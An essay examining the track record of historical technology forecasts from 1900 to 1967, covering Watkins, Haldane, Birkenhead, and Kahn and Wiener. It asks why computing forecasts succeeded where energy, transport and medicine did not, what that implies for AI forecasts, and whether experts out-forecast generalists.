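Watkins's experts wrongly expected strawberries as large as apples, peas as large as beets, and the near extermination of mosquitoes, flies and rats. The entry on oranges was partly right. Refrigerated ships did bring fresh fruit from the southern hemisphere in winter, but oranges did not grow in the suburbs of Philadelphia. Alexander Rose noticed such mixed entries in *The next (last) 100 Years* (Rose, 2007) and counted 29 predictions in the article, while Mental Floss checked 26. A hit rate would depend on how many predictions a scorer counted and how they scored the mixed entries.

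The numerical forecasts were also wrong. Watkins predicted a population of 350 to 500 million for America and its possessions, but the 2000 census counted 281 million. He expected average life expectancy to rise from 35 years to 50. Playing in the World Game's *Predictions from 1900* gives the actual figures as about 47 in 1900 and 77 in 2000, so both of his figures were too low and the gain was twice as large as he expected.

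Haldane thought that within a century factories would turn wood fiber into sugar and starch about as cheap as sawdust, but they have not. His forecast of a complete synthetic diet within 120 years stays open until 2043 but looks unlikely. Birkenhead expected laboratories to grow beefsteak from a "parent" steak, and farming to be abolished or in decay by 2030. Researchers cooked a laboratory-grown burger in 2013, and Singapore approved the sale of cultured chicken in 2020, so meat can be grown this way, but farms still produce practically all the world's meat.

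The most famous forecast in *Daedalus* is ectogenesis, the growth of a baby entirely outside the body. In the student's essay, the first such child is born in 1951, and by about 2073 fewer than 30 percent of English children are "born of woman". In reality, the first baby conceived outside the body was not born until 1978, and she developed in her mother's womb. Saunders mentions human embryos grown for 13 days in 2016 and an artificial womb tested on sheep in 2017. A speaker quoted in Progress Educational Trust's *100 Years of Daedalus* says full ectogenesis is still scientifically impossible and also illegal in many jurisdictions.

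One of Haldane's medical forecasts did much better. He predicted that chemists would isolate the substance whose loss causes menopause, and that doctors would use it to ease the transition. Chemists isolated the first estrogen in 1929, and doctors have prescribed hormones for this purpose for decades.

Saunders judges that most of Haldane's predictions have come true, which seems generous given how the ones with dates fared. Saunders also credits Haldane with foreseeing genetic modification, but the sentence he quotes comes from a passage about selective breeding. Birkenhead was overconfident about medicine. He expected rejuvenation by injection and thought the end of epidemic disease by 2030 was "fairly certain", as quoted in BBC News's *Strange predictions for the future from 1930*.

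### The limits they set

Birkenhead wrote in his preface that a wise man "proclaims nothing impossible". He and the others still set limits, and the table lists the clearest ones.

| Claimed limit | Reason given | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Watkins: air-ships will not compete for passengers or freight | None | Wrong for passengers, mostly right for freight |
| Haldane: induced radioactivity will probably have no commercial use | Thermodynamics | Wrong; Britain opened a large nuclear power station in 1956 |
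| Haldane: no message can outrun light | Physical law | Holds |
| Haldane's student essay: by 1940, fertilizer and crossbreeding can add little more to wheat yields | Limits of known methods | Wrong; world yields have more than tripled since 1961, largely by these methods |
| Ernest Betts, 1928: film will still be silent in a hundred years | The nature of the art | Wrong within a few years |
| Birkenhead: petrol airliners will reach about 300 miles an hour and fly 500 miles at most | Weight of engine and fuel | Wrong |
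| Birkenhead: electric aircraft are unpromising in any circumstances | Weight of motors | Holds for airliners |
| Birkenhead: no power will bomb an enemy's industrial cities | Economic interdependence | Wrong by 1940 |
| Birkenhead: a disastrous shortage of copper appears inevitable | Limited ores | Wrong; mines produce over ten times as much as in 1930 |

Six of the nine limits failed, two hold and one is mixed. This count is rough, because the texts contain vaguer limits that someone else might add, and it matters less than the reasons for each result.

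Haldane was right that physical law limits how quickly people can exchange messages, but his number was off. He put the shortest possible delay between any two people at 1/24 of a second, the time light would take to pass straight through the Earth. A signal that follows the surface halfway round needs about 1/15 of a second. He also doubted that induced radioactivity would have commercial uses, on thermodynamic grounds that he said he could hardly summarize. Physicists did not discover the neutron until 1932 or nuclear fission until 1938. Those discoveries did not overturn thermodynamics, so he had presumably applied it to the wrong process.

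Birkenhead wrongly doubted that petrol aeroplanes would ever run a regular Atlantic service, and favored airships for the route. He reasoned with some care that a petrol engine has to lift its own fuel, and that the load is heaviest at takeoff. He added that engineers already knew roughly how far such engines could improve, and that the steam locomotive had gained no important new principle in sixty years. Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in petrol-engined flying boats in 1939, and petrol airliners were cruising at over 300 miles an hour by the 1950s.

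In the same chapter, Birkenhead also forecast aeroplanes powered by "molecular energy" that would fly at 600 miles an hour and 50,000 feet, putting New York a few hours from London. Jets burning kerosene have come close to this since the late 1950s. He was therefore nearly right about the journey but wrong about the engine, and he also set the limit for the old engine too low.

He also expected law and politics, his own subjects, to change least. He thought the British Empire would survive even if its center moved to Canada or Australia. He judged it extremely unlikely that a woman would become Speaker of the House of Commons, but Betty Boothroyd did in 1992. He mentioned a woman archbishop of Canterbury as a theoretical possibility, and the Church of England chose Sarah Mullally in 2025. A reviewer in The Spectator (1930) guessed that the book's fantastic, scientific part would prove truer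 than its serious political part. The reviewer was right about the politics, but the scientific predictions have a mixed record.

### Wrong about what is possible, when, or how people would use it?

The largest group of errors concerned how people would use technologies. Others concerned what was possible, such as the limits on nuclear power and petrol aeroplanes. There were also errors of timing, as the pocket telephone came far later than forecast and wind power far earlier.

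Watkins described an Atlantic liner that would ride on a film of air and reach Liverpool in two days. Engineers built hovercraft on that principle from 1959, but Atlantic passengers travelled by plane instead. Watkins also expected pneumatic tubes to deliver shopping to every home. Tubes carried mail and cash, but vans proved more convenient. Oliver Stewart's 1927 volume in the series predicted that autogiros, small aircraft with a free-spinning rotor, would make short flights and flying boats long ones. Saunders notes that flying boats had a glamorous period, then lost out as airliners got larger and countries built more airports.

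Birkenhead repeatedly assumed that a better product would completely replace the old one. He predicted that synthetic rubber would soon drive natural rubber off the market and that artificial silk would replace cotton. Chemists succeeded in making both substitutes, but natural rubber still meets close to half of rubber demand and cotton makes up about a fifth of textile fiber. He also expected cheap power to cut the factory week to between 16 and 24 hours. Output per hour rose greatly, but people took much of the gain as higher pay and more goods.

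This sorting depends on which forecasts one picks. Still, predicted ceilings on what a technology can do seem to fail for different reasons than forecasts of how far it will spread. Knowing some physics would have helped with forecasts of nuclear power, but not with forecasts of how long people would choose to work.

### The missing computer

Watkins and Haldane do not describe anything like a general-purpose computer, a machine that can carry out any calculation once someone has written the instructions. Neither does Birkenhead in his chapters on industry, war and daily life. Saunders found no author in the series who imagined one, though the first electronic computers were only about 15 years away.

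The forecasts mention thinking machines, but more as a fear or a wish than as a prediction. Haldane began with the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's vision of engines that take over human activities one by one and finally take control of the planet from humanity. He asked whether that vision was correct but predicted no such machine. H. Stafford Hatfield, another author in the series, thought the next need was a "mechanical brain". Saunders suggests that mechanical calculators had become so good that hardly anyone thought such a brain would have to be electronic. By 1940, before British codebreakers had built their electronic computer Colossus, Haldane was writing about "Machines that Think".

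Birkenhead also came close to predicting uncrewed spacecraft. He imagined crewless tanks steered by wireless from a distant control room, using television cameras in their noses. But in his chapter on the air, he imagined that the first travelers to Mars would send back a few observations and die there. Uncrewed spacecraft have sent back observations from Mars since 1965.

A hit rate calculated from these texts, like one from Kott and Perconti's list, would leave out what nobody foresaw. Nobody had forecast a limit on computing either. Saunders adds obesity and the revival of religious fundamentalism to the things the series missed. Instead of obesity, Watkins's experts expected a country so fit that anyone unable to walk ten miles would count as a weakling.

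### Which old forecasts survive

All of this evidence comes from texts that somebody had a reason to remember. The Saturday Evening Post praised Watkins as an exception, remarking that most of the forecasts published each new year are soon forgotten. In April 1930 the United Press Association reported on Birkenhead's book under the heading *Startling Prophecies*, and led with his predictions that power would be limitless, television three-dimensional and disease almost eliminated.

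Later editors also select which old forecasts to present. In 2012 the BBC revived Watkins's forecasts under the headline *Ten 100-year predictions that came true*, which History News Network reprinted. An anthology of forecasts from the magazine Popular Mechanics was instead titled *The Future That Never Was*. Peter Turchin, who studies historical trends mathematically, points out in *It's tough to make predictions, especially about the future* that this title is misleading. The anthology includes a failed 1951 forecast of personal helicopters, but also a successful 1937 forecast of microwave cooking. Historians face a similar problem, according to Peter Bowler's *A History of the Future*. The period's novels were mostly gloomy about technology, while popular science magazines of the same years were full of hope.

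Forecasts of little change have probably been lost most often. Someone who said in 1900 that ships would still carry most of the world's goods in 2000 was right, but editors had no reason to reprint the forecast. A confident "never" that failed makes a much better story. Reprinting mostly the failures would make old limits look more fragile than they were. Wise's broader count of American predictions found that forecasts of no change did about as well as forecasts of change, which is a reason to suspect that this has happened.

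## Which technologies were overestimated or underestimated?

By 1967 forecasters could no longer overlook the computer, as Haldane and Birkenhead had. That year Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed one hundred innovations they expected before 2000. The list appeared in their book *The Year 2000* and, with small differences, in the journal *Daedalus* (*Toward the Year 2000*, 1967). The list runs from lasers to artificial moons, and every item has the same deadline, so it allows a fairer comparison between fields than forecasts from different decades.

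### How the judges scored the list

Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* relied on eight judges from industry and universities. As Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the method, each judge independently rated every forecast on a five-point scale:

1. Bingo: a truly remarkable prediction that had come true.
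2. Okay: a good prediction that had come true.
3. Not Yet: it had not happened but still might.
4. Oops: just wrong.
5. What?: short for "What were they thinking?"

A forecast counted as accurate if its eight ratings averaged 2 or lower, and about 45 percent did. This rule is strict, since a forecast that seven judges rated "Okay" and one rated "Not Yet" averaged 2.125 and did not count as accurate. The scale also mixes whether something happened with whether predicting it was impressive.

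The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for months or years, human hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for mining and power generation, and cheap ground-based missile defense. The judges agreed most about plainly worded forecasts, such as the one on satellite broadcasts, and least about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

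Others have graded the same list. Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, found that 49 percent had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 percent had come close. Rantanen (2007), a Finnish technology journalist, credited only about 20 of the hundred. Rantanen did not credit the laser forecast because people used lasers less than predicted, although Albright's judges had put it among the four best. By 2000 lasers read every compact disc and carried most long-distance telephone calls, so the judges have the stronger case. Rantanen also cites a Japanese government agency, which found in 1996 that 26 percent of 588 developments forecast in 1970–71 had come about.

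Albright then sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 percent were right in computers and communication. In each of the other eight (transport and infrastructure, health, materials, defense, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle), no more than about half were right. Roughly twenty of the hundred forecasts seem to concern computers and communication. If so, about 16 of those came true, compared with only about 29 of the other eighty, or 36 percent. Kott and Perconti's military forecasts were also more accurate for computing and communication than for guns and vehicles, so the pattern is not limited to one list.

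### How overconfident were Kahn and Wiener?

Kahn and Wiener wrote in the book that "a responsible opinion" could be found to argue a great likelihood for each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. If they were 90 percent sure of every item, the 45 successes each have a squared gap of 0.01 and the 55 failures each have one of 0.81:

B = 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45

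The gap between 90 percent confidence and a 45 percent success rate accounts for about 0.20 of the 0.45 Brier score, since (0.9 − 0.45)² is about 0.20. The remaining 0.25 comes from giving every item the same probability when about half of them fail.

By Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who always says 90 percent beats one who always says 50 percent only if more than 70 percent of the forecasts come true. On the estimates above, Kahn and Wiener's computer and communication forecasts exceed that threshold and score 0.17, while the other eighty fall short and score about 0.52.

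According to Muehlhauser, the authors denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future in the book, and it is hard to imagine anyone expecting nearly all of such radical and specific items to happen. They may have meant only that 90 to 95 percent of the items had "a great likelihood" of coming true, which could be anything from 65 to 90 percent. Even if it meant 65 percent, their Brier score would be 0.29, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time.

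Muehlhauser nevertheless leans toward the harsher reading, because the book follows the hundred with 25 "less likely" possibilities that it describes as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 are probabilities of 17 to 83 percent, so the book's authors must have considered each item on the main list more than 83 percent likely.

The article in Daedalus gives some support to each side. Its heading calls the innovations "likely", but the text describes them as areas in which innovation "will almost certainly occur". A forecast about an area is easier to get right than one about a specific invention, so the judges may have read some items more strictly than the authors intended. The authors also say they included the last fifty items partly to show how easily anyone could produce such a list, which gives little reason to think they weighed each one.

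### Six fields compared

The table pairs an overestimate with an underestimate in each of six fields. Several come from the sociologist Daniel Bell's opening essay in the Daedalus issue, which includes his own predictions and others he collected. Some of the underestimates come from the older texts discussed above.

| Field | Overestimated | Underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1967: 370,000 megawatts of nuclear power in the European Economic Community by 2000. The same countries had about 90,000. (Deployment) | 1923: large-scale wind power in England in 400 years. It took less than 100. (Deployment) |
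| Space | 1967: permanent lunar bases and interplanetary travel by 2000. (Mostly deployment) | 1967: no satellite navigation among the hundred innovations. GPS was in full service by 1995. (Deployment) |
| Transport | 1967: hovercraft make the wheel and the highway obsolete by 2000. (Deployment) | 1930: petrol airliners fly 500 miles at most. (Feasibility) |
| Medicine | 1967: human hibernation by 2000. (Feasibility) | 1900: American life expectancy rises by 15 years in a century. It rose by about 30. (Both) |
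| Materials | 1967: widespread use of paper clothes. (Deployment) | 1930: a disastrous copper shortage. Engineers learned to work much poorer ores. (Feasibility) |
| Computing | 1967: household robot maids by 2000. (Feasibility) | 1967: tens of thousands of computer terminals in American homes and offices. By 2000, 54 million households had a computer. (Deployment) |

Twelve chosen examples cannot be used to estimate rates. In four of the six overestimates, though, engineers could largely have built the technology, but few people used or paid for it.

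The nuclear forecast comes from Open Philanthropy's list of predictions precise enough to judge. Its term "installed power" must mean nuclear power, because the starting figure of 3,700 megawatts for 1970 is far below the six countries' total capacity. Reactors worked, and France came to get about three quarters of its electricity from them, but other countries built few or stopped building them. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament similarly overestimated some climate technologies. Kahn and Wiener also expected magnetohydrodynamic and thermionic generators, which turn heat into electricity without a turbine, but neither became a significant source of power.

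The other half of Kahn and Wiener's space item, a permanently crewed satellite, came true almost exactly on time. Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000. Astronauts landed on the moon two years after the forecast, so the lack of a moon base is due more to a lack of money than to a lack of a way to get there. Nobody has shown that people can travel safely to another planet. Kahn and Wiener also listed recoverable boosters for cheap launches, and SpaceX first landed a booster after an orbital launch in 2015.

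The media theorist Marshall McLuhan made the prediction about hovercraft. Kahn and Wiener expected giant supersonic jets and individual flying platforms. In *The future is not what it used to be*, a newspaper column about their list, Kay (1998) observed that an Atlantic flight in 1999 would be essentially the same service as in 1969. From 1976, Concorde crossed in about half the time, but it carried few people at high fares.

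Medical forecasts have a mixed record. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) counts artificial organs among the successful forecasts that 82 experts made for Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). Kay counted Kahn and Wiener's "relatively effective appetite and weight control" among the failures, which was fair in 1998. American regulators approved semaglutide for obesity in 2021, so this forecast was about two decades early.

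Many of the forecasts about materials, such as "new or improved materials for equipment and appliances," were so general that they could hardly fail. The exception in the table is paper clothes, which Kahn and Wiener gave as an example of an innovation that would matter because it would be everywhere. Shops sold paper dresses in the late 1960s, but the fashion soon passed.

Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted the robot maid, which he imagined as a box with one large eye, several arms, and pads for moving about. Bell made the low forecast for computer terminals, expecting about a thousandth as many home computers as Americans had by 2000, despite thinking the computer's impact would be "vast".

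### Why computing did better

Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computing and communication had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable for long enough that anyone could see the trend. Cheaper equipment also lets more people experiment, which Albright thinks keeps the trend going. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, estimates that computer performance grew by about 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, after improving perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War. Albright's explanation fits the forecasts of the 1920s as well as those of 1967, since Haldane had no such trend to extend.

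Extending a trend worked at least once outside electronics. In a discussion printed in the same issue of Daedalus, the oceanographer Roger Revelle used simple extrapolation to predict that the air would hold about 25 percent more carbon dioxide in 2000 than in 1900. The increase was almost exactly 25 percent.

But other long trends broke. The engineer J. Storrs Hall argues in *Where Is My Flying Car?* that the energy available to civilization grew by about 7 percent a year for some 300 years, then flattened in the 1970s. Kay similarly argues that the Hudson Institute, where Kahn and Wiener worked, expected far more progress in transport, materials and drugs than happened, as anyone projecting from past progress would have. Albright's advice to look for sustained trends is sound, but in 1967 the trend in energy use looked at least as well established as the one in computing, and was far older.

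Hall's main explanation is energy. In an interview for WhoWhatWhy's *Why Doesn't Our Technology Live Up to Our Science Fiction?*, he said he had estimated how much energy each old prediction would have required. Those needing less than about 10 kilowatts per person, roughly what Americans use now, generally came true, and those needing significantly more did not. In Big Think's *What Science Fiction Got Wrong*, the physicist James Kakalios attributes energy technology's lag behind information technology to chemical bonds, which limit the energy in any non-nuclear fuel, so jet packs and flying cars had no equivalent of the shrinking transistor.

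This explanation fits supersonic travel and flying cars better than it fits much of Kahn and Wiener's list. None of the four worst-rated forecasts failed because households lacked energy. Hibernation would use less energy than staying awake, and nuclear explosives release large amounts of energy. Memory drugs and programmed dreams, which Kahn and Wiener also expected, would need almost no energy. Hall also made the energy estimates knowing which predictions had failed, and Arb's difficulty ratings have the same weakness.

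Hall blames government for much of the shortage of energy. In Overcoming Bias' *Elois Ate Your Flying Car*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Hall's claims that regulation raised the cost of nuclear plants tenfold and that parts for certified aircraft cost ten times what they otherwise would. Hanson agrees, and estimates that on the old trend each person would now use about 30 times as much energy, mostly nuclear. Growth of 7 percent a year does multiply energy use about thirtyfold in fifty years, but Hall's 7 percent is for the whole civilization and includes population growth, so the gain per person would have been smaller.

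Seliger's (2020) review of *Where Is My Flying Car?* offers a simpler explanation: flying is hard, takes a lot of energy and ends in catastrophe when it goes wrong, and people already drive badly in two dimensions. Concorde is a useful test because Britain and France paid for it and wanted it to succeed, yet only 14 entered airline service. Hall concedes that it was not economically viable, and in the interview he treats regulation as a smaller obstacle to supersonic flight than energy. Regulation is a more convincing explanation for nuclear power than for aircraft, and it doesn't explain hibernation at all.

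Forecasters have also misjudged demand. Kay remarked that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but that people did not want them. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, an essay by a writer who thinks the human factor is the main difficulty in forecasting, adds cases where people wanted far more than anyone expected, including railways, cars and mobile phones. It also recalls that many people expected railways to do away with horses. Britain's horse population kept growing until 1905, partly because horses were needed to carry railway freight to the stations.

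Demand can explain why forecasters overestimated paper clothes and underestimated pocket telephones, but it is easier to explain past errors this way than to predict demand in advance. In the 1970s, Ken Olsen, who led the computer maker DEC, doubted that homes needed computers, which seemed as sensible at the time as doubting that shoppers wanted automated stores.

These explanations overlap, and none covers every field. Falling costs best explain why computing forecasts succeeded. Energy and expense explain much of the disappointment in space and transport. The worst medical forecasts probably failed because nobody knew how to make humans hibernate and no trend was leading there.

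### Were the computing forecasts accurate or only bold?

Albright's method counts a forecast as correct if the innovation arrived by 2000, even if the technology had advanced much further by then, so even cautious forecasts come true in a field that moves faster than anyone expects. "Pervasive business use of computers" would have been correct if every firm had owned one machine for its payroll. An 80 percent success rate therefore shows that computing got at least as far as Kahn and Wiener predicted in most respects, but not that they knew how far it would go.

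The forecasters missed miniaturization and pictured people at terminals connected to a giant central machine. They also did not know how fast computer performance would grow. Growth of 55 percent a year for 33 years multiplies performance about two million times. A guess of 35 percent a year, which would still have been spectacular for any other industry, would have given a factor of about 20,000, roughly 100 times too low. Kay notes that electronics was the one area where projecting the past would have underestimated change.

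Kay and Rantanen are a little unfair to say that Kahn and Wiener failed to foresee the personal computer. Item 84 on their list is a home computer that would "run" the household and communicate with the outside world, and item 81 is a personal pager, "perhaps even" a two-way pocket phone. But in item 75 they expected homes and businesses to rent time on shared computers by the meter, as they buy electricity, which suggests that they had only half grasped how cheap processing would become. In *Technological predictions*, a review of forecasts from 1903 to 1970, Wang finds that communications succeeded far beyond what most futurists had imagined.

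Kahn and Wiener described all one hundred innovations as almost certain, so they did not single out computing as the field to trust. Most of the computing and communication items, including three of the four best-rated forecasts on the list, are among the last fifty, which they added partly to show how easy such lists are to write. If they had seen that computing was more predictable than medicine, they could have been less sure about hibernation. It seems they were equally bold in every field, and their boldness proved justified in computing.

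### What follows for AI

AI runs on the hardware whose progress made these forecasts come true, and it shares the long record of rising capability and falling cost that Albright considers decisive. That is a reason to take forecasts based on measured trends in computing more seriously than similar forecasts about aircraft or drugs. The record also counts against skeptics, since someone who had rejected every one of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication would have been wrong about four times in five. In every other field, the same person would have been right at least half the time.

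The 80 percent success rate does not apply to any particular claim about AI. Most of the successes were about storing, copying and sending information, and the items closest to AI did worse. Item 76 was a forecast that computers would help with translation, teaching, medical diagnosis and design and, "to some degree", serve as a general intellectual collaborator. By 2000 they helped with design and calculation, but machine translation was crude and nobody would have called a computer an intellectual collaborator. Hundreds of millions of people now use one that way, so the forecast was right about what was possible but about two decades early. A claim that computers could never do this would have been wrong, though a claim that they could not do it by 2000 would have been right.

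Kahn and Wiener's list also contains no ceiling claims, so Albright's figures don't directly measure how often those fail. The four-in-five figure applies to denying things that two optimists thought nearly certain. It is safer to doubt that AI will reach a level few forecasters expect.

Forecasts of what AI will do in other fields should be judged partly by the record of those fields. An AI system may design a drug quickly, but the drug still needs clinical trials, and a better reactor design still needs a site, a license and a buyer. AI may also be losing the advantage in energy use that computing had over transport. Home computers in 2000 each drew about a hundred watts, while the largest AI data centers now draw about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces. If Hall is right that predictions failed when they needed too much energy, forecasts that depend on ever larger data centers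 face a risk that applied more to the supersonic jet than to the pocket telephone.

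## Did experts forecast better than outsiders?

Kahn and Wiener wrote about subjects ranging from lasers to human hibernation, and nobody is a specialist in all of them. One might expect people writing about their own subjects to have done better. Wise examined this using American predictions from 1890 to 1940. *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980) reports that the sample contained 1,556 predictions.

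When Wise checked the predictions, fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise, and unrelated to expertise in the subject of the prediction. Wise concluded that experts and non-experts seemed to predict equally well.

Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, described the same results a little differently, writing that people with experience in the relevant field seemed to do slightly better. A small advantage would fit both descriptions. If experts had made half of the 1,556 predictions, a gap of less than about five percentage points between them and everyone else could easily be chance. Even a somewhat larger gap could be chance if a few people made many of the predictions. A large advantage, such as 60 percent against 40, would have stood out.

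Expertise may have made so little difference partly because predictions about a technology's effects had a poor record, and technical training helps little with those. An electrical engineer in 1900 knew more than most people about lamps, but not about how electric light would change family life. Predictions of no change also did about as well as predictions of change, so experts could not have gained much just by being more cautious or more daring than other people.

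Armstrong concluded more broadly, from Wise's study and many others, that expertise beyond a minimal level adds little to forecasts of change. In one experiment he cites, psychologists with doctorates, trainees and undergraduates listened to ten-minute interviews with clients and predicted how each client would answer personality tests. The psychologists did no better than the trainees, though both groups beat the undergraduates. In a 1950 study, 26 experts forecast 123 events in their own fields, and expertise had a small but statistically significant link to accuracy. Armstrong advised hiring the cheapest expert. Most of his evidence came from finance and psychology, where forecasting horizons are short, and he acknowledged that the rule might not hold everywhere. He also thought experts were useful for assessing a current situation, rather than forecasting how it would change.

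### Nuclear weapons and national borders

Few studies compare specialists with other forecasters over more than a decade, and Tetlock and colleagues ran the most careful of them. In 1988 they asked 13 people how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to officially declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they put similar questions to 34 people and added 40 about whether a country's borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

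The researchers identified specialists mainly from forecasters' own reports that they had studied or written about the subject. Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were specialists in nuclear proliferation, and 9 of the 34 were specialists in border disputes. The rest served as generalists, though they were educated professionals, not members of the public.

On nuclear weapons, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the generalists. A forecaster who knew the overall rate of such changes in advance and gave that probability every time would have scored about 0.078. When specialists gave a country more than a 50 percent chance, the event failed to happen 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for generalists. On borders, the two groups scored nearly the same, with 0.097 for the specialists and 0.092 for the generalists.

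The table shows average 25-year forecasts for seven countries from *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the same researchers' reply to their critics, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues.

| Country | Declared nuclear power by the deadline? | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
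| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
| Taiwan | No | 1% | 7% |

The specialists gave higher probabilities to the three countries that tested weapons and lower ones to most of those that did not. Their worst miss was Iran. Their ability to tell the two groups apart also held up better over time than the generalists' did. The researchers measured this as the chance that a country that went nuclear had received a higher probability than one that did not, so guessing would give 0.5. Specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at twenty-five, while generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

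This evidence is weaker than the statistics suggest. The researchers tested the specialists' advantage on 126 averages, one for each combination of country and time horizon, but the event happened only in India, Pakistan and North Korea. A few specialists who had followed those three countries closely could account for much of the result. Forecasters also made about one judgment a minute and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65 percent of their answers were zero. The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and they described their own evidence as wobbly.

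### Why expertise helped on one topic only

Political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of three scholars who commented on the study, suggested that expertise helps when the causes of an event are fairly regular, but not so regular that anyone can see them. To build a nuclear bomb, a country needs certain materials, skills and money, and leaders who want one enough to accept sanctions. Someone who knows these conditions can check each country against them. But borders change for many unrelated reasons, and few people specialize in both Quebec separatism and the border between Ethiopia and Eritrea.

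Another commentator, Poast, argued in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that nuclear programs are so technical that outsiders overestimate how easy it is to build a weapon. That fits the generalists' forecasts for Saudi Arabia and Taiwan, but not those for Pakistan and North Korea, which were too low. Etel Solingen proposed that generalists relied on a single theory, that states with dangerous neighbors and unreliable protectors eventually arm themselves. This would explain why they gave higher probabilities than specialists to six of the eight countries that the theory singles out but that never armed. It explains less well why they were so unsure about Pakistan, which had a hostile neighbor with a bomb. The simplest reading of the table is that generalists knew too little about each country to move far from the middle of the probability scale.

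In 1997 the researchers also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The proliferation specialists' average answers were 5, 11, 29 and 40 percent, and everyone else's were 13, 18, 30 and 42. The two groups disagreed about the near future but nearly agreed about the next 50 and 100 years, so the specialists' better record doesn't help in choosing a long-range estimate.

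No such war had happened by 2022, so the specialists, who had given lower probabilities, had the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If a weapon had gone off in combat before 2007, they would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues point out that when experts dismiss a risk more firmly than other people do, one surprise can reverse the ranking. Similarly, specialists who are more confident than outsiders that a limit will hold will have the better score every year until someone passes it, when the ranking could reverse.

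### Deep knowledge and past mistakes

Luu, the blogger who rated Kurzweil's predictions 7 percent accurate, viewed expertise more favorably. According to Luu, accurate forecasters knew one field in depth and had learned from their earlier errors. Steve Yegge, a software engineer who had worked at Amazon and Google, got 50 percent of his predictions right. Luu could not score Bill Gates and other early Microsoft leaders because they seldom gave dates, but they were remarkably good at judging which technologies would matter.

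The poor forecasters applied a few big ideas to every subject. Michio Kaku, who scored 3 percent, is a physicist and said he had interviewed more than 150 scientists for his 1997 book, but most of his predictions were outside his field. He expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020 but fiber optics to survive, and Luu attributes the difference to the weight Kaku gave to anything he regarded as "quantum". Another physicist, Gerard O'Neill, spent more pages than any other futurist in the group on why earlier forecasters had failed, but he still expected many space colonies by about 2010.

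However, Luu picked the good forecasters from memory, and people are more likely to remember engineers whose forecasts came true than equally knowledgeable ones whose forecasts did not. Gates also had an unusual advantage because his company could build some of what he predicted. The economist Bryan Caplan's perfect score is weak support for Luu's account, because betting against bold claims takes good judgment but not necessarily deep technical knowledge.

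Luu's finding contradicts Wise's less than it seems to, because Wise asked whether experts as a group were more accurate, while Luu looked at a few outstanding people. A profession may include excellent forecasters even if its average member is mediocre. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), by the two researchers who run Arb, the firm that scored Asimov, reviewed more recent contests and found the same gap in the evidence, with hardly any research comparing the best experts with the best generalists.

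Their review also challenged the claim, widely repeated after a leak to the Washington Post, that talented amateurs had beaten American intelligence analysts by 30 percent. The underlying study found a gap of 35 percent, but it had combined the amateurs' forecasts by a more effective method than the analysts'. A like-for-like comparison gave the amateurs a 10 percent advantage, which was not statistically significant. Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, has said it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

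In another contest, with 217 questions on infectious disease, experienced forecasters did 3 percent better than the average expert. Experts who also had forecasting experience did best. That result supports both halves of Luu's account, though these questions had short horizons. Someone forecasting the technology of 2070 won't learn how far off the forecast was in time to use the lesson, as someone forecasting next month's case numbers can.

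### Educated opinion and the futurists

Outsiders include both educated people with no special interest in future technology and futurists, who write mostly about it. H. G. Wells was a futurist. *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, in Wilson Quarterly, reports a count in which about 80 percent of the dozens of predictions in his book *Anticipations* (1901) were at least partly right. "At least partly" is a lenient standard, and the count doesn't cover what other educated people expected in 1901.

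Muehlhauser compared futurists with educated opinion in a short post, *Futurism's Track Record*, several years before his review of formal forecasting exercises. His impression was that educated opinion "almost always massively underestimates" what will become technically feasible. He thought futurists judge feasibility far better, unless their forecasts grossly violate known physics, but often expect things too soon. He also thought they are as bad as everyone else at predicting social consequences or which products will sell.

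Muehlhauser called this an impression, formed by tracking down old predictions and reading histories of invention. If it is right, educated people's sense that something is impossible would be a poor guide to capability ceilings, and futurists' dates would be too early.

Settled cases would show this pattern even if neither group had any special skill, because an undated claim that a technology is possible or impossible can be settled only by someone building it, which proves that it was possible.

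Many cases are unsettled, and for those Muehlhauser looked at which way informed opinion had moved. In 1955 few intellectuals apart from Alan Turing, John von Neumann and I. J. Good thought that machines could match general human intelligence. More thought so by 1980, and still more when Muehlhauser wrote. He took this as evidence for Turing and Good and against skeptics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Progress in AI since then has made this example much stronger. But the general method is awkward because it relies on educated opinion today to show that educated opinion was wrong in the past.

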